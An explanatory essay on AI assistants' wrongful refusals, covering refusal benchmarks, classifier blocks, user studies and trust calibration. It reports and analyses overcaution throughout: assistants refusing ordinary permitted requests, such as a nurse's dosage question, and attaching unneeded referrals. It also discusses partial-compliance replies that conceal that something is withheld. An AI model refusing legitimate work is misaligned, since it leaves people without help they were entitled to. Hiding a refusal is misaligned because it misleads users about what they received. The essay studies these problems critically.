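# Can an AI assistant rebuild user trust after a wrongful refusal?

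## Wrongful refusals, service recovery and trust

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude decline some requests, usually because an answer might help someone do harm. Some of these refusals are wrongful, meaning that the assistant should have helped, and the rest are justified. Language model researchers also call a wrongful refusal a false refusal or an over-refusal. It leaves the user without an answer, and it may also change what the user expects of the assistant next time. Companies have a similar problem when they let a customer down, and marketing researchers have studied extensively what they can do about it afterwards.

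Suppose a nurse on a night shift asks an AI assistant how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) it takes to damage the liver. A patient has swallowed too many tablets, and she wants to know how worried to be. The assistant says it can't help and gives her the number of a crisis line. Her question doesn't mention a ward or a patient, and someone planning an overdose might word it the same way.

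*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) includes a cruder example of a wrongful refusal, in which a small language model declined to explain how to blow up a balloon on the ground that the information could cause harm. Anyone who reads the question can see that mistake without knowing who asked. But a careful stranger who read only the nurse's one line might also have hesitated. The refusal she received was reasonable given the text but wrong about the user. It still counts as wrongful because she had a good claim to an answer and the assistant had better options than a flat no. It could have asked why she needed the figure. It could also have partially complied by giving general information, such as that an overdose can need urgent treatment before any symptoms appear, while withholding the details that look risky.

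People sometimes disagree about which requests are harmless. In *ORFUZZ*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 20 volunteers to judge prompts from existing over-refusal tests. One was a question about how to make a convincing replica of a university degree as a prop. Half of the volunteers found it benign, and the other half suspected diploma fraud.

### Where refusals come from

Quite different mechanisms could have produced the reply the nurse sees. The model may have written the refusal because its training taught it to treat requests like hers as harmful. Such training can teach a model to react to surface wording. Kim and Kim split the example answers that developers use in safety training into a stock refusal sentence and the reason that follows it, then trained copies of the same model on different parts. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained on both parts answered 39% of a set of harmless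 questions containing alarming words, compared with 71% for a copy trained on the reasons alone. The second copy also complied with slightly more harmful requests on one of two safety tests (6% against 2%). These are small open models, so the experiment is evidence about a mechanism but only weak evidence of how often the commercial assistants of 2026 refuse.

A model may also decline because it lacks the knowledge or context to answer. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) lists inability and missing context among the reasons models give, alongside inappropriate content. An honest "I don't know the threshold" would not be a wrongful refusal, and Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases by defining over-refusal as the refusal of a benign request for a safety-related reason. But "I can't help with that" can mean either "cannot" or "should not", and the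 nurse cannot tell which.

Some companies also run separate classifiers, programs that scan a request or the answer as it forms and stop the exchange if it looks dangerous. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 test prompts to six models and used the technical codes they returned to identify what caused each refusal. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the classifier blocked 794 prompts and the model itself refused 790. Of the blocked prompts, 517 came from sets that their makers had labelled benign. Classifiers blocked 146 prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Filters that check the finished answer hardly ever triggered.

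A user whose request is blocked may not see a refusal. When a classifier stopped a request to Claude Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 could answer instead. If the user does see a refusal, any attempt at repair has to account for whether the model or a filter produced it. Jordan points out that only refusals written by the model can respond to the conversation around them. If a filter stopped the nurse's question, telling the assistant that she is a nurse may not help.

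### Service failure and recovery

In marketing research, a service failure is service that falls below what the customer expected, and service recovery is whatever the provider does to put it right. *Boundary-breaking opportunities in service failure and recovery* (Mirza, Grégoire and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 earlier reviews of the field and 116 recent articles, and describes a broad consensus on its concepts, including the distinction between outcome failures and process failures. In an outcome failure, the customer does not get the service itself, as when a hotel loses a booking. In a process failure, something goes wrong in how the provider delivers the service, as when a receptionist is rude. The nurse experienced both, since she did not get the figure and the assistant responded to her as a possible suicide risk.

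Customers also ask who was responsible for a failure, whether it is likely to happen again, and whether the provider could have prevented it. These questions are hard for refused users, who can rarely tell from the reply whether the refusal came from a model or a filter.

Customers judge the fairness of a provider's attempt to make amends in three respects, which the literature calls distributive, procedural and interactional justice. Distributive justice concerns the result, which here means whether the nurse got her figure in time to use it. Procedural justice concerns how she got it, such as whether it took one line of clarification or five rounds of pleading. Interactional justice concerns how she was treated, including whether she received courtesy and an honest account of what happened. An apology without the figure may improve how she feels treated, but it doesn't improve the result.

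These ideas apply only partly to AI assistants. Service researchers define failure by the customer's expectations, but an assistant has good reason to disappoint people more often than a hotel does. By that definition, refusing to help someone poison a relative is a service failure if the person expected help. Evidence that a gesture wins customers back therefore applies only when the refusal was wrongful, and an assistant attempting recovery may not have enough information to determine that. Firms also often compensate customers, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be in a free chat.

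### Satisfaction, trust and reliance

Satisfaction is a user's judgment of a past encounter. Trust is her expectation that the assistant will be dependable the next time it matters. Reliance is what she does with the assistant's output, as distinct from the trust she reports. The three can diverge. The nurse may be annoyed about the crisis line and still trust the assistant to convert units. She may report high trust in a survey but check every dose in a handbook, or she may distrust the assistant and keep using it because nothing else is available at three in the morning. A study that measures only one of the three therefore cannot show what happened to the other two. Users also need calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the assistant is at the task in question, so higher trust is not always better.

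Trust also depends on whether the user is judging the assistant's ability, integrity or goodwill. Users who trust its ability are confident that it can do the job, which here includes telling a clinical question from a cry for help. Those who trust its integrity are confident that it is honest and keeps to acceptable principles, and those who trust its goodwill are confident that it serves their interests. When users judge an assistant's integrity and goodwill, they are probably partly judging the company that built it.

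Different refusals plausibly damage different kinds of trust. The balloon refusal looks like incompetence. The nurse might instead conclude that the assistant considers her a danger to herself, or that its maker cares more about avoiding blame than about her patient. If the assistant claims to be unable to help when the real reason is a policy, a user who finds out has grounds to doubt its honesty. These are conjectures, and research on over-refusal rarely tests them. Kim and Kim, for example, state in their introduction that false refusals reduce user trust, but their experiments measure only models' responses, not users' trust.

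### How common wrongful refusals are in 2026

Developers report very low rates of wrongful refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) covers harmless questions on sensitive subjects in seven languages. The model refused none of them when testers reached it directly through the programming interface, and 0.34% on claude.ai, the consumer site, where Anthropic's standing instructions precede each conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% and 1.54% respectively. On harmless questions about suicide and self-harm, the category nearest to the nurse's, Fable 5.1 refused none through the interface and 0.45% on the site. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 to refuse harmless requests or to load its answers with judgmental caveats.

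Both companies ran these tests without the filters used in the finished product, so the figures leave out a major source of refusals. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers will still block some benign work out of caution, though with fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports results from two outside testing firms that encountered Fable 5's earlier filters. Artificial Analysis saw the model hand over to the older one on roughly 8% of tasks, and Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Handovers seem less common in ordinary use. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data in which more than 95% of sessions had none. Those data cover real sessions, which test sets do not, but they do not separate mistaken blocks from justified ones.

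Researchers outside the companies compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts. XSTest consists of 250 handwritten safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. OR-Bench is far larger, and its "hard" part collects prompts that several earlier models had refused. FalseReject is a newer set of benign prompts designed to provoke refusals. Jordan ran all three in August 2026 and used two other models to judge each reply. The figures below are percentages of prompts refused.

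| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, refusals by the model | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, blocks by the classifier | 1.2 | 17.4 | 13.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

Wrongful refusals have almost disappeared on XSTest, but clearly not on the harder sets. On OR-Bench-Hard, Opus 5 has the lowest refusal rate if only the model's own refusals count, but its rate is higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's once the filter's blocks are added. Not every refusal on OR-Bench-Hard is wrongful, however. When Zhang and colleagues showed volunteers a sample of its supposedly benign prompts, the volunteers classed about half as harmful by majority vote. One of these prompts was a request for ways to express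 controversial opinions online while avoiding detection. Haiku 4.5's 32.8% is therefore better read as a sign of how cautious the model is than as an error rate.

Refusal rates vary most in specialist work. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on protein-design tasks that differed only in how dangerous the target protein was. On the benign tasks, which involved ordinary human proteins, refusal rates ranged from 0% for four of the models to 91.5% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, up from 33.3% for Opus 4.6. That increase did not improve safety, because both versions refused every task in the most dangerous group. A low refusal rate does not prove good judgment either, since Llama 3.3 refused none of the benign tasks and almost none of the dangerous ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 came closest to distinguishing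 between the two, refusing 3.0% of benign tasks and 81.7% of dangerous ones. Counting only outright refusals understates the problem, because 20.0% of all models' replies to the benign tasks were refusals and a further 18.0% hedged, left things out or answered a narrower question.

Refusals also depend on the kind of task and the words around it. Anthropic's four models in that study refused 10.1% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 100% of benign requests to make a protein more stable. Weidener and colleagues also varied the standing instructions that precede the user's message, using 36 of their prompts and five models. Refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by between 26.7 and 86.7 for the other three. Some of the variation is due to chance, so the nurse might get her figure by asking again. Jordan sent each benign prompt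 that a model had refused four more times, unchanged, and between 2% and 15% of them, depending on the model, got a mixture of refusals and answers. These shares are rough because they change considerably with the rule for handling disagreements between the judges.

Older refusal rates are out of date, and the decline has been uneven. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, from 2025, already reported a refusal rate of 0.08% on benign requests. Among open models, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B refused 87% of requests to rate how offensive a text was while playing an assigned persona, and that the later Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. They counted refusals by looking for openings such as "I'm sorry", which can overcount them. In Jordan's data, a similar method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges found 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal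 phrase and then answers.

These benchmarks all grade replies to a single message, and their makers can label only the text because no real user sent it. They are good at catching the balloon kind of mistake but poorly suited to the nurse's question. A test designer who saw only her one line could group it with the harmless medical questions, where a refusal counts as an error, or with what Anthropic calls requests posing potential risk, where a refusal counts as a success. OpenAI does test ambiguous conversations about self-harm, but it looks for harmful intent that becomes clear over several messages, and the nurse's problem is the reverse. Tests that allow a benign clarification, a follow-up message in which the user reveals a legitimate purpose, come closer to her situation. Refusals like hers could be fairly common even in a model that scores close to zero on XSTest.

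## What a wrongful refusal does to trust

After the refusal, the nurse still doesn't know how worried to be about her patient. Finding the figure in a handbook two minutes later would solve that problem. Whether she also trusts the assistant less depends on why she thinks it refused. She may think it didn't have the figure, that a company rule forbade the answer, or that it mistook her for someone planning an overdose.

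If the user attributes the refusal to a gap in the assistant's knowledge, she loses trust only in its ability. If she attributes it to a company rule, she loses trust in the company's goodwill and may expect the same obstacle on other medical questions. If she thinks the assistant suspected her, the damage is probably worse, because she knows the suspicion is unfounded and may doubt both the assistant's ability and its goodwill. These links remain conjectures, because the large studies of refusals measure users' satisfaction or preference but not how users explain the refusal.

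The wording of a refusal can influence what users think caused it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, draw on linguistic research into how people turn each other down. A speaker who claims to be unable to help takes the blame, one who cites a rule shifts it to an outside authority, and one who calls the request wrong puts it on the person who asked. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, and most of the models gave ethical reasons for refusing. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, also found that chatbots' refusals open apologetically and then moralise. A moral reason may suit a harmful request, but in a wrongful refusal it would imply that an innocent user had asked for something bad. Li and colleagues did not test harmless prompts. When a filter stops the exchange, the user may get only an error message, with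 no reason given.

### Satisfaction after a refusal

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, came close to testing wrongful refusals directly. They had 480 people in the United States each rate eight single replies, for a total of 3,840 ratings. The questions sounded neutral, and each came with a motive for the participant to adopt. For example, a request for classic jokes could come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone who wanted to adapt the jokes to offend a particular group. For some participants, the chatbot answered when the motive was harmless and refused when it was harmful. For the rest it did the reverse, so it wrongly refused their harmless requests.

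The refusals took four forms: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal with an offer of something safer, and partial compliance. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction averaged about 5.5 after a full answer. It was 3.45 points lower after a flat refusal and 1.41 points lower after partial compliance, with the other two forms in between. The participant's motive explained almost none of the variation. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate more on writing thoughtful refusals and less on detecting intent.

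The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The calculation that gave motive such a small role also included participants' ratings of how well the reply matched their expectations. Those ratings are close to satisfaction itself, so including them may have hidden much of any effect motive had. The participants were also role-playing, and someone who pretends to be planning a Ponzi scheme loses nothing when a chatbot won't help. Many of the questions, such as how vaccines work, were so mild that a refusal would annoy anybody.

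The paper also reports that people with harmful motives reacted worse to refusals than wrongly refused people did, but this doesn't follow from its regression. In this design, a participant's motive and whether the chatbot refused together determine whether the chatbot behaved correctly, so the regression cannot estimate separate effects for all three. Only the totals for each group are meaningful, and for flat refusals they show that wrongly refused people reacted worse. The table shows these totals as differences from the ratings of people who had a harmless motive and got a full answer.

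| Form of refusal | Satisfaction, wrongly refused | Satisfaction, harmful motive | Willingness to use again, wrongly refused | Willingness to use again, harmful motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.94 | −3.28 | −3.47 | −2.82 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.16 | −2.54 | −2.65 | −2.06 |
| Offer of something safer | −3.01 | −2.80 | −2.56 | −2.29 |
| Partial compliance | −1.56 | −1.58 | −1.43 | −1.34 |

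After a flat refusal, wrongly refused people were about two-thirds of a point less satisfied than people with harmful motives. The gap disappeared when the chatbot partially complied. The published figures don't include margins of error for these totals, so the smaller gaps may be noise. The survey had no question about trust, and the closest substitute is willingness to use the chatbot again.

The partial-compliance replies in this study were deliberately vague and never mentioned that they were leaving anything out, yet participants rated them about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason. The nurse might read a few general sentences about paracetamol and the liver and conclude that no clear threshold exists. She would be more satisfied than after a flat no, but she would have a false belief about both the drug and the assistant. Replies that openly declined and then offered something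 safer scored much worse, so some of the advantage of partial compliance may come from hiding the refusal. Zheng and colleagues did not test a reply that gives general information and also states what it is withholding.

Models rarely use partial compliance. It made up only 4% of the replies that Li and colleagues collected in 2026, although they used harmful prompts and a somewhat different definition of partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues found that reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked it last.

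### Choosing another model

Another way to measure the damage is to see what people choose when they have an alternative. On the website Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, sees replies from two models and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, trained a classifier to sort the replies in almost 50,000 of these comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Technical refusals, in which the model lacked some ability or information, won 16%. Ethical refusals, based on safety, law or propriety, won 8%.

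Technical refusals often concern things no model could do, such as quoting today's gold price, so the competing replies may have failed too. But technical refusals still did better than ethical ones when the competing reply was an ordinary answer, winning 13% of comparisons against 4%. This fits the idea that people forgive an assistant more readily for being unable to answer than for being unwilling or for suspecting them. Pasch's data do not include users' reasons, though, and another result complicates this explanation. Replies that raised an ethical concern and then answered anyway won 27% of comparisons with ordinary answers, so users seem to mind the missing answer much more than the moral remark.

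These percentages cover all refusals, justified and wrongful. To separate them roughly, Pasch ran the ethically refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags unsafe content. It left 70% of them unflagged, including many jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% of comparisons and lost 55%, while refusals of flagged prompts won 11% and lost 43%. Users therefore probably penalise wrongful refusals more, but they penalised the others heavily too. The tool is an imperfect guide to which refusals were wrongful, since it might well flag the nurse's question.

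Users' preference for a model that answers is also poor evidence that it deserves more trust. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), users rated false answers above refusals, even though they recognised the false answers as less accurate than true ones.

Refusals may also affect which models people use. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses data from the same website, now called LMArena, to build a discrete choice model, a statistical model of how people pick among options. It covers both whether users make risky requests and which language model they think responds best, given that some will refuse. Proprietary models gave better answers and held larger market shares than open-source models, but they also refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for the risky requests. Kireyev and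 Vitorino estimate that the market could become more concentrated in favour of proprietary models if every model had to follow the same moderation policy.

This evidence is about reliance and covers all refusals. A user who takes risky requests to an open-source model may have lost trust in the stricter one, or she may trust it as much as before and know that it won't help with those requests. The nurse could likewise use one assistant for drug questions and another for everything else.

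Some users show their annoyance more directly. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, analysed more than 700,000 assistant messages from 2023 chats, each paired with the user's next message. The odds of a hostile message were about twice as high after a refusal (odds ratio 1.97). When they allowed for hostility in the user's previous message, the ratio fell only to 1.72. The word list they used to detect hostility was often wrong, and the association doesn't prove that refusals cause hostility. The chats also include many attempts to get round safeguards, so many of the refusals were probably justified.

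### Refusals in mental health support

A disappointing reply on a comparison website does the user little harm. People who turn to language models for mental health support may have far more at stake. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 such users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed 6 users and 10 professionals. Only 13 of the surveyed users had met a refusal themselves. Because the numbers are so small, the study is useful for understanding what a refusal can do to a person but little use for estimating how often refusals happen. Tang and colleagues divide the experience of being refused into five phases.

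First, users form expectations before any refusal. One man came to think of ChatGPT as a friend, partly because of newspaper articles. A disabled woman used a chatbot to save her energy for the people she was able to see. Even a participant who regarded the chatbot as a tool felt "kind of betrayed" when it refused to help during an online quarrel.

A wrongful refusal often rests on a misreading of what the user wants. One man mentioned to a chatbot that a single drink now tires him, though he could have had a couple in his youth. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. This was clearly a wrongful refusal, since he hadn't asked for medical advice. Although it looked like a simple misunderstanding, he felt that the system was no longer on his side and came to doubt the goodwill of whoever was behind it. He also began to worry about privacy and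 what might happen to the things he had told it. Another user was exploring ritual uses of a prayer when the model replied that it couldn't break curses. That user later described the chatbot's deflections as insulting.

The third phase concerns how the refusal is worded. Participants distinguished hard refusals, in which the assistant says no outright, from soft ones, in which it steers the conversation elsewhere. The disabled woman felt shame when she first met a hard refusal, but over time she came to prefer them because soft refusals were "camouflaged" and made it harder to tell what was going on. Her preference contrasts with the ratings that Zheng and colleagues collected, in which the disguised refusal scored highest. Their participants saw each reply once, whereas she had had time to learn the pattern. Disguising a refusal may protect satisfaction at first but damage trust in the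 assistant's integrity later, although one person's account is weak evidence for that.

In the fourth phase, many refusals refer the user to professional help. The man who had mentioned alcohol felt "infantilized" because he already knew doctors existed. The disabled woman was wary of crisis lines because a call might bring the police to someone's door. The man who thought of ChatGPT as a friend, and who lives ten minutes from a hospital, later decided it had been right to send him for help. The professionals generally favoured referrals, but one warned that a bare phone number could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them".

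In the last phase, after the refusal, some users came to accept it, and one switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. Another understood that the machine was trying to be safe but "still felt like nobody could help me". A professional said that she sometimes has to break a client's trust by reporting that the client is suicidal, but that she can then work on repairing the relationship. She doubted that an AI could do the same.

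Tang and colleagues did not sort these refusals into wrongful and justified ones, and the man near the hospital evidently thought his was justified. The survey results were also milder than the interviews. Participants rated the psychological impact of refusal scenarios from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), and the averages were close to the midpoint (3.64 for users and 4.07 for professionals), even though the scenarios came from news stories and Reddit posts, where people mostly report bad experiences. Together, the two groups expected the long-term effects (4.07) to be better than the short-term ones (3.49). A refusal can be the right decision even if it hurts at the time, so a user's distress does not show that the assistant made a mistake.

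### False alarms and misses

Automation researchers have long studied a similar problem in warning systems, which can sound when there is no danger (a false alarm) or stay silent when there is (a miss). According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007), the two errors affect users differently. As false alarms become more common, operators respond less to the alarm, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. As misses become more common, operators stop taking silence as a sign that all is well. In some experiments, false alarms also made operators rely less on silence, while misses did not reduce their response to alarms.

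A wrongful refusal resembles a false alarm, because the assistant signals danger where there is none, while answering a harmful request resembles a miss. If the analogy holds, wrongly refused users will pay less attention to the assistant's later warnings, including the correct ones. Suppose the nurse returns a week later and the assistant warns her against giving two drugs together. She may remember the crisis line and ignore the warning, and her under-reliance could harm a patient. The studies of refusals described above did not test for this, but the man who had mentioned alcohol compared the advice to see a doctor with the warning on a packet of headache pills, which he thought practically nobody follows.

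The cry wolf effect does not always occur, even with real alarms. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined the alerts that warn controllers when two aircraft may come too close. Of these alerts, 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded late. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so they had other ways of seeing the danger.

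A controller who disbelieves an alert can carry on working, but the nurse who disbelieves a refusal still doesn't have the figure. She can reword the question, explain who she is, try another assistant or give up. If users do learn to discount refusals, they are therefore more likely to show it by finding workarounds or leaving than by ignoring warnings. A user who discovers that an invented job title gets her an answer may stop taking refusals seriously without using the assistant any less, so the company wouldn't see the change in its usage figures.

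Users also see an unrepresentative sample of the assistant's decisions. The nurse knows her own purpose, so she can recognise a false alarm about her intentions at once. But she almost never sees a miss, where the assistant gives a stranger a harmful answer, and she doesn't see the justified refusals that stopped someone else from doing harm. Most of what she learns about the safeguards comes from the times they got in her way, so she will probably think them less accurate than they are. This makes it hard for users to learn from ordinary use how much to trust a refusal.

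People who hear a smoke detector go off over burnt toast doubt the detector, but they have no reason to feel insulted, because a false alarm isn't an accusation. Research on alarms is therefore a better guide to lost confidence in an assistant's ability than to lost confidence in its goodwill.

The analogy works best for the parts of a reply that the user can ignore, such as caveats, safety warnings and referrals. The nurse couldn't override the refusal, but she could ignore the crisis line number. If the same number appears every time she asks about an overdose, she may stop noticing it, even when a patient needs it.

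## Measuring whether restored trust is calibrated

Suppose the assistant apologises to the nurse and gives her the figure. She then rates her trust in the assistant at 6 on a seven-point scale, up from 3 just after the refusal. She is better off only if the assistant warrants that much trust, which her rating doesn't measure. A courteous apology might raise the rating even if the assistant were no better at recognising questions like hers.

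The rating also combines the belief that the assistant's answers are correct with the belief that its refusals are warranted. A wrongful refusal is mainly evidence about the second belief. The assistant gave the nurse no false figure, so she has little new reason to double-check its unit conversions, although an assistant that misread one question may misread others. She has a much stronger reason to doubt its next refusal on overdoses. A single question about trust cannot show which belief the refusal damaged or which the apology restored.

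### Calibrated trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes two ways trust can be miscalibrated. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to notice that the navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the automation's capabilities, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers.

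Trust can be right on average and still be a poor guide, so Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely it tracks a particular function of the system (functional specificity) or the system's changes over time (temporal specificity). If an assistant wrongly refuses half of the nurse's overdose questions and none of her equally frequent unit-conversion questions, and she expects it to refuse a quarter of each, her estimate is right overall but wrong for both kinds of question. She also needs to revise her estimate if the company replaces the filter.

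Lee and See wrote about equipment such as autopilots, which don't refuse requests on moral grounds. Their framework still fits if we treat refusing as one of the assistant's functions, with its own reliability.

### Ratings and behaviour

People's reported trust only partly predicts their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice (a correlation of 0.425). *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) reports higher correlations, between 0.80 and 0.95, but the researchers first pooled all the decisions made at each level of trust, which smooths out differences between people.

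Their study is more useful for showing which mistakes go with which level of trust. Doctors diagnosed invented patients, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis, and could then change their own. Afterward, they learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust. When they disagreed with the AI and their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. A repair that only raises trust may therefore lead users to reject fewer correct answers but accept more wrong ones.

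Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, score the two kinds separately. A participant makes a decision, sees the advice and then decides again. Cases in which the participant and the AI agreed at the start don't count, because nobody can tell who was relying on whom. The other cases give two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance** = cases in which the user switched to correct advice ÷ all cases in which the user began wrong and the advice was right.
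- **Relative self-reliance** = cases in which the user kept a correct decision ÷ all cases in which the user began right and the advice was wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues used these rates in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. For half of them, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% with highlighting and 29.6% without, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while relative self-reliance hardly differed (69.5% with and 71.9% without). Average trust on a seven-point scale was also similar, at 4.40 with highlighting and 4.45 without, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

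Combining the two rates into one score can hide whether people got better at telling good advice from bad. If the advice is usually right, the score goes up when people simply follow it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

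*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found no agreed set of measures. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' two rates, relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance. These studies concern advice, but the rates also apply fairly well to refusals. People who send a request usually think it deserves an answer, so they nearly always disagree with a refusal at first. For refusals, relative self-reliance is the share of wrongful refusals that users contest, and relative AI reliance is the share of justified refusals that they accept.

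### Signal detection applied to refusals

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily she says yes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to spot an AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs. The nurse is in a similar position when she wonders whether a refusal is a mistake.

The numbers in this example are invented. Over several months, the assistant refuses 40 of the nurse's requests. Twenty of the refusals are wrongful, like the one about paracetamol, and twenty are justified, such as a refusal to find out where a former patient now lives. She contests a refusal if she objects or explains her purpose and asks again, and she accepts it if she drops the request. Contesting a wrongful refusal is a hit, and contesting a justified one is a false alarm.

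Before any repair she contests 12 of the 20 wrongful refusals, a hit rate (H) of 0.60, and 4 of the 20 justified ones, a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.20. The measure of how well she tells them apart is called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, and smaller proportions become negative. If she contested both kinds equally often, d′ would be zero. For the nurse before repair, and then after two different repairs, the calculation is:

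- Before repair: z(0.60) − z(0.20) = 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09
- After repair A: z(0.80) − z(0.20) = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68
- After repair B: z(0.20) − z(0.05) = −0.84 − (−1.64) = 0.80

A second measure, the criterion c, is the negative of the average of the two z values. A higher c means she is more reluctant to contest anything.

| | Wrongful refusals contested | Justified refusals contested | All refusals accepted | d′ | c |
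|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 24 of 40 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| After repair A | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 20 of 40 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| After repair B | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 35 of 40 | 0.80 | 1.24 |

Repair A might be an explanation that the assistant treats dosage questions with no stated purpose as possible self-harm. The nurse then contests four more of the wrongful refusals but no additional justified ones, so she has learned something about when the assistant goes wrong. Repair B might be a warm apology with an assurance that the assistant refuses only when safety requires it. After that, she accepts almost every refusal, including 16 of the 20 wrongful ones. If the company measured trust by counting accepted refusals, it would conclude that repair B had worked and repair A had backfired.

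Repair B's lower d′ is only weak evidence that the nurse got worse at telling wrongful refusals from justified ones. If she had told them apart as well as before while contesting only 4 wrongful refusals, we would expect her to contest about 0.5 justified refusals, and she contested one. With so few refusals, chance could easily explain either change in d′. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise in c after repair B. The apology clearly made her more compliant, but it may or may not have made her worse at spotting mistakes.

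Half of the refusals in the example are wrongful. If fewer than one in five were, the nurse would judge more refusals correctly after repair B than after repair A, because accepting a refusal would usually be right. Repair B would then be the better repair if both kinds of mistake mattered equally, but they rarely do. Contesting a justified refusal may take her a minute, while accepting a wrongful one may leave a patient waiting.

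Other summaries of the same counts can mislead. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tests ways of improving reliance on language models, divides the rate at which people follow correct advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. The corresponding ratio for accepted refusals is 2 before repair, 4 after repair A and 1.2 after repair B. For contested refusals, the ratios are 3, 4 and 4, which makes the two repairs look equally good. The size of d′ is the same whichever response the researcher counts.

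Real people may do much worse than this nurse. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and the detection of deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of only about 0.4. The nurse has an advantage over these people because she knows why she asked, but she may not know what makes a request dangerous.

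### Trust dampening

Trust dampening is the deliberate lowering of trust that is too high. The idea comes from research on robots, where a standard reference is *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020). According to *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021), a robot should dampen a person's trust if the person overestimates its reliability, and repair that trust if the person underestimates it.

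A refused user may need to trust the assistant more in one respect and less in another. The nurse may trust its answers too little, because she is annoyed, and still trust its refusals too much. A suitable message would tell her that the mistake doesn't affect the assistant's unit conversions, but that the assistant often turns down legitimate questions about overdoses, so she should state her purpose or go straight to a handbook. After reading it, she might give the assistant a lower overall trust rating, although she would know better when to rely on it.

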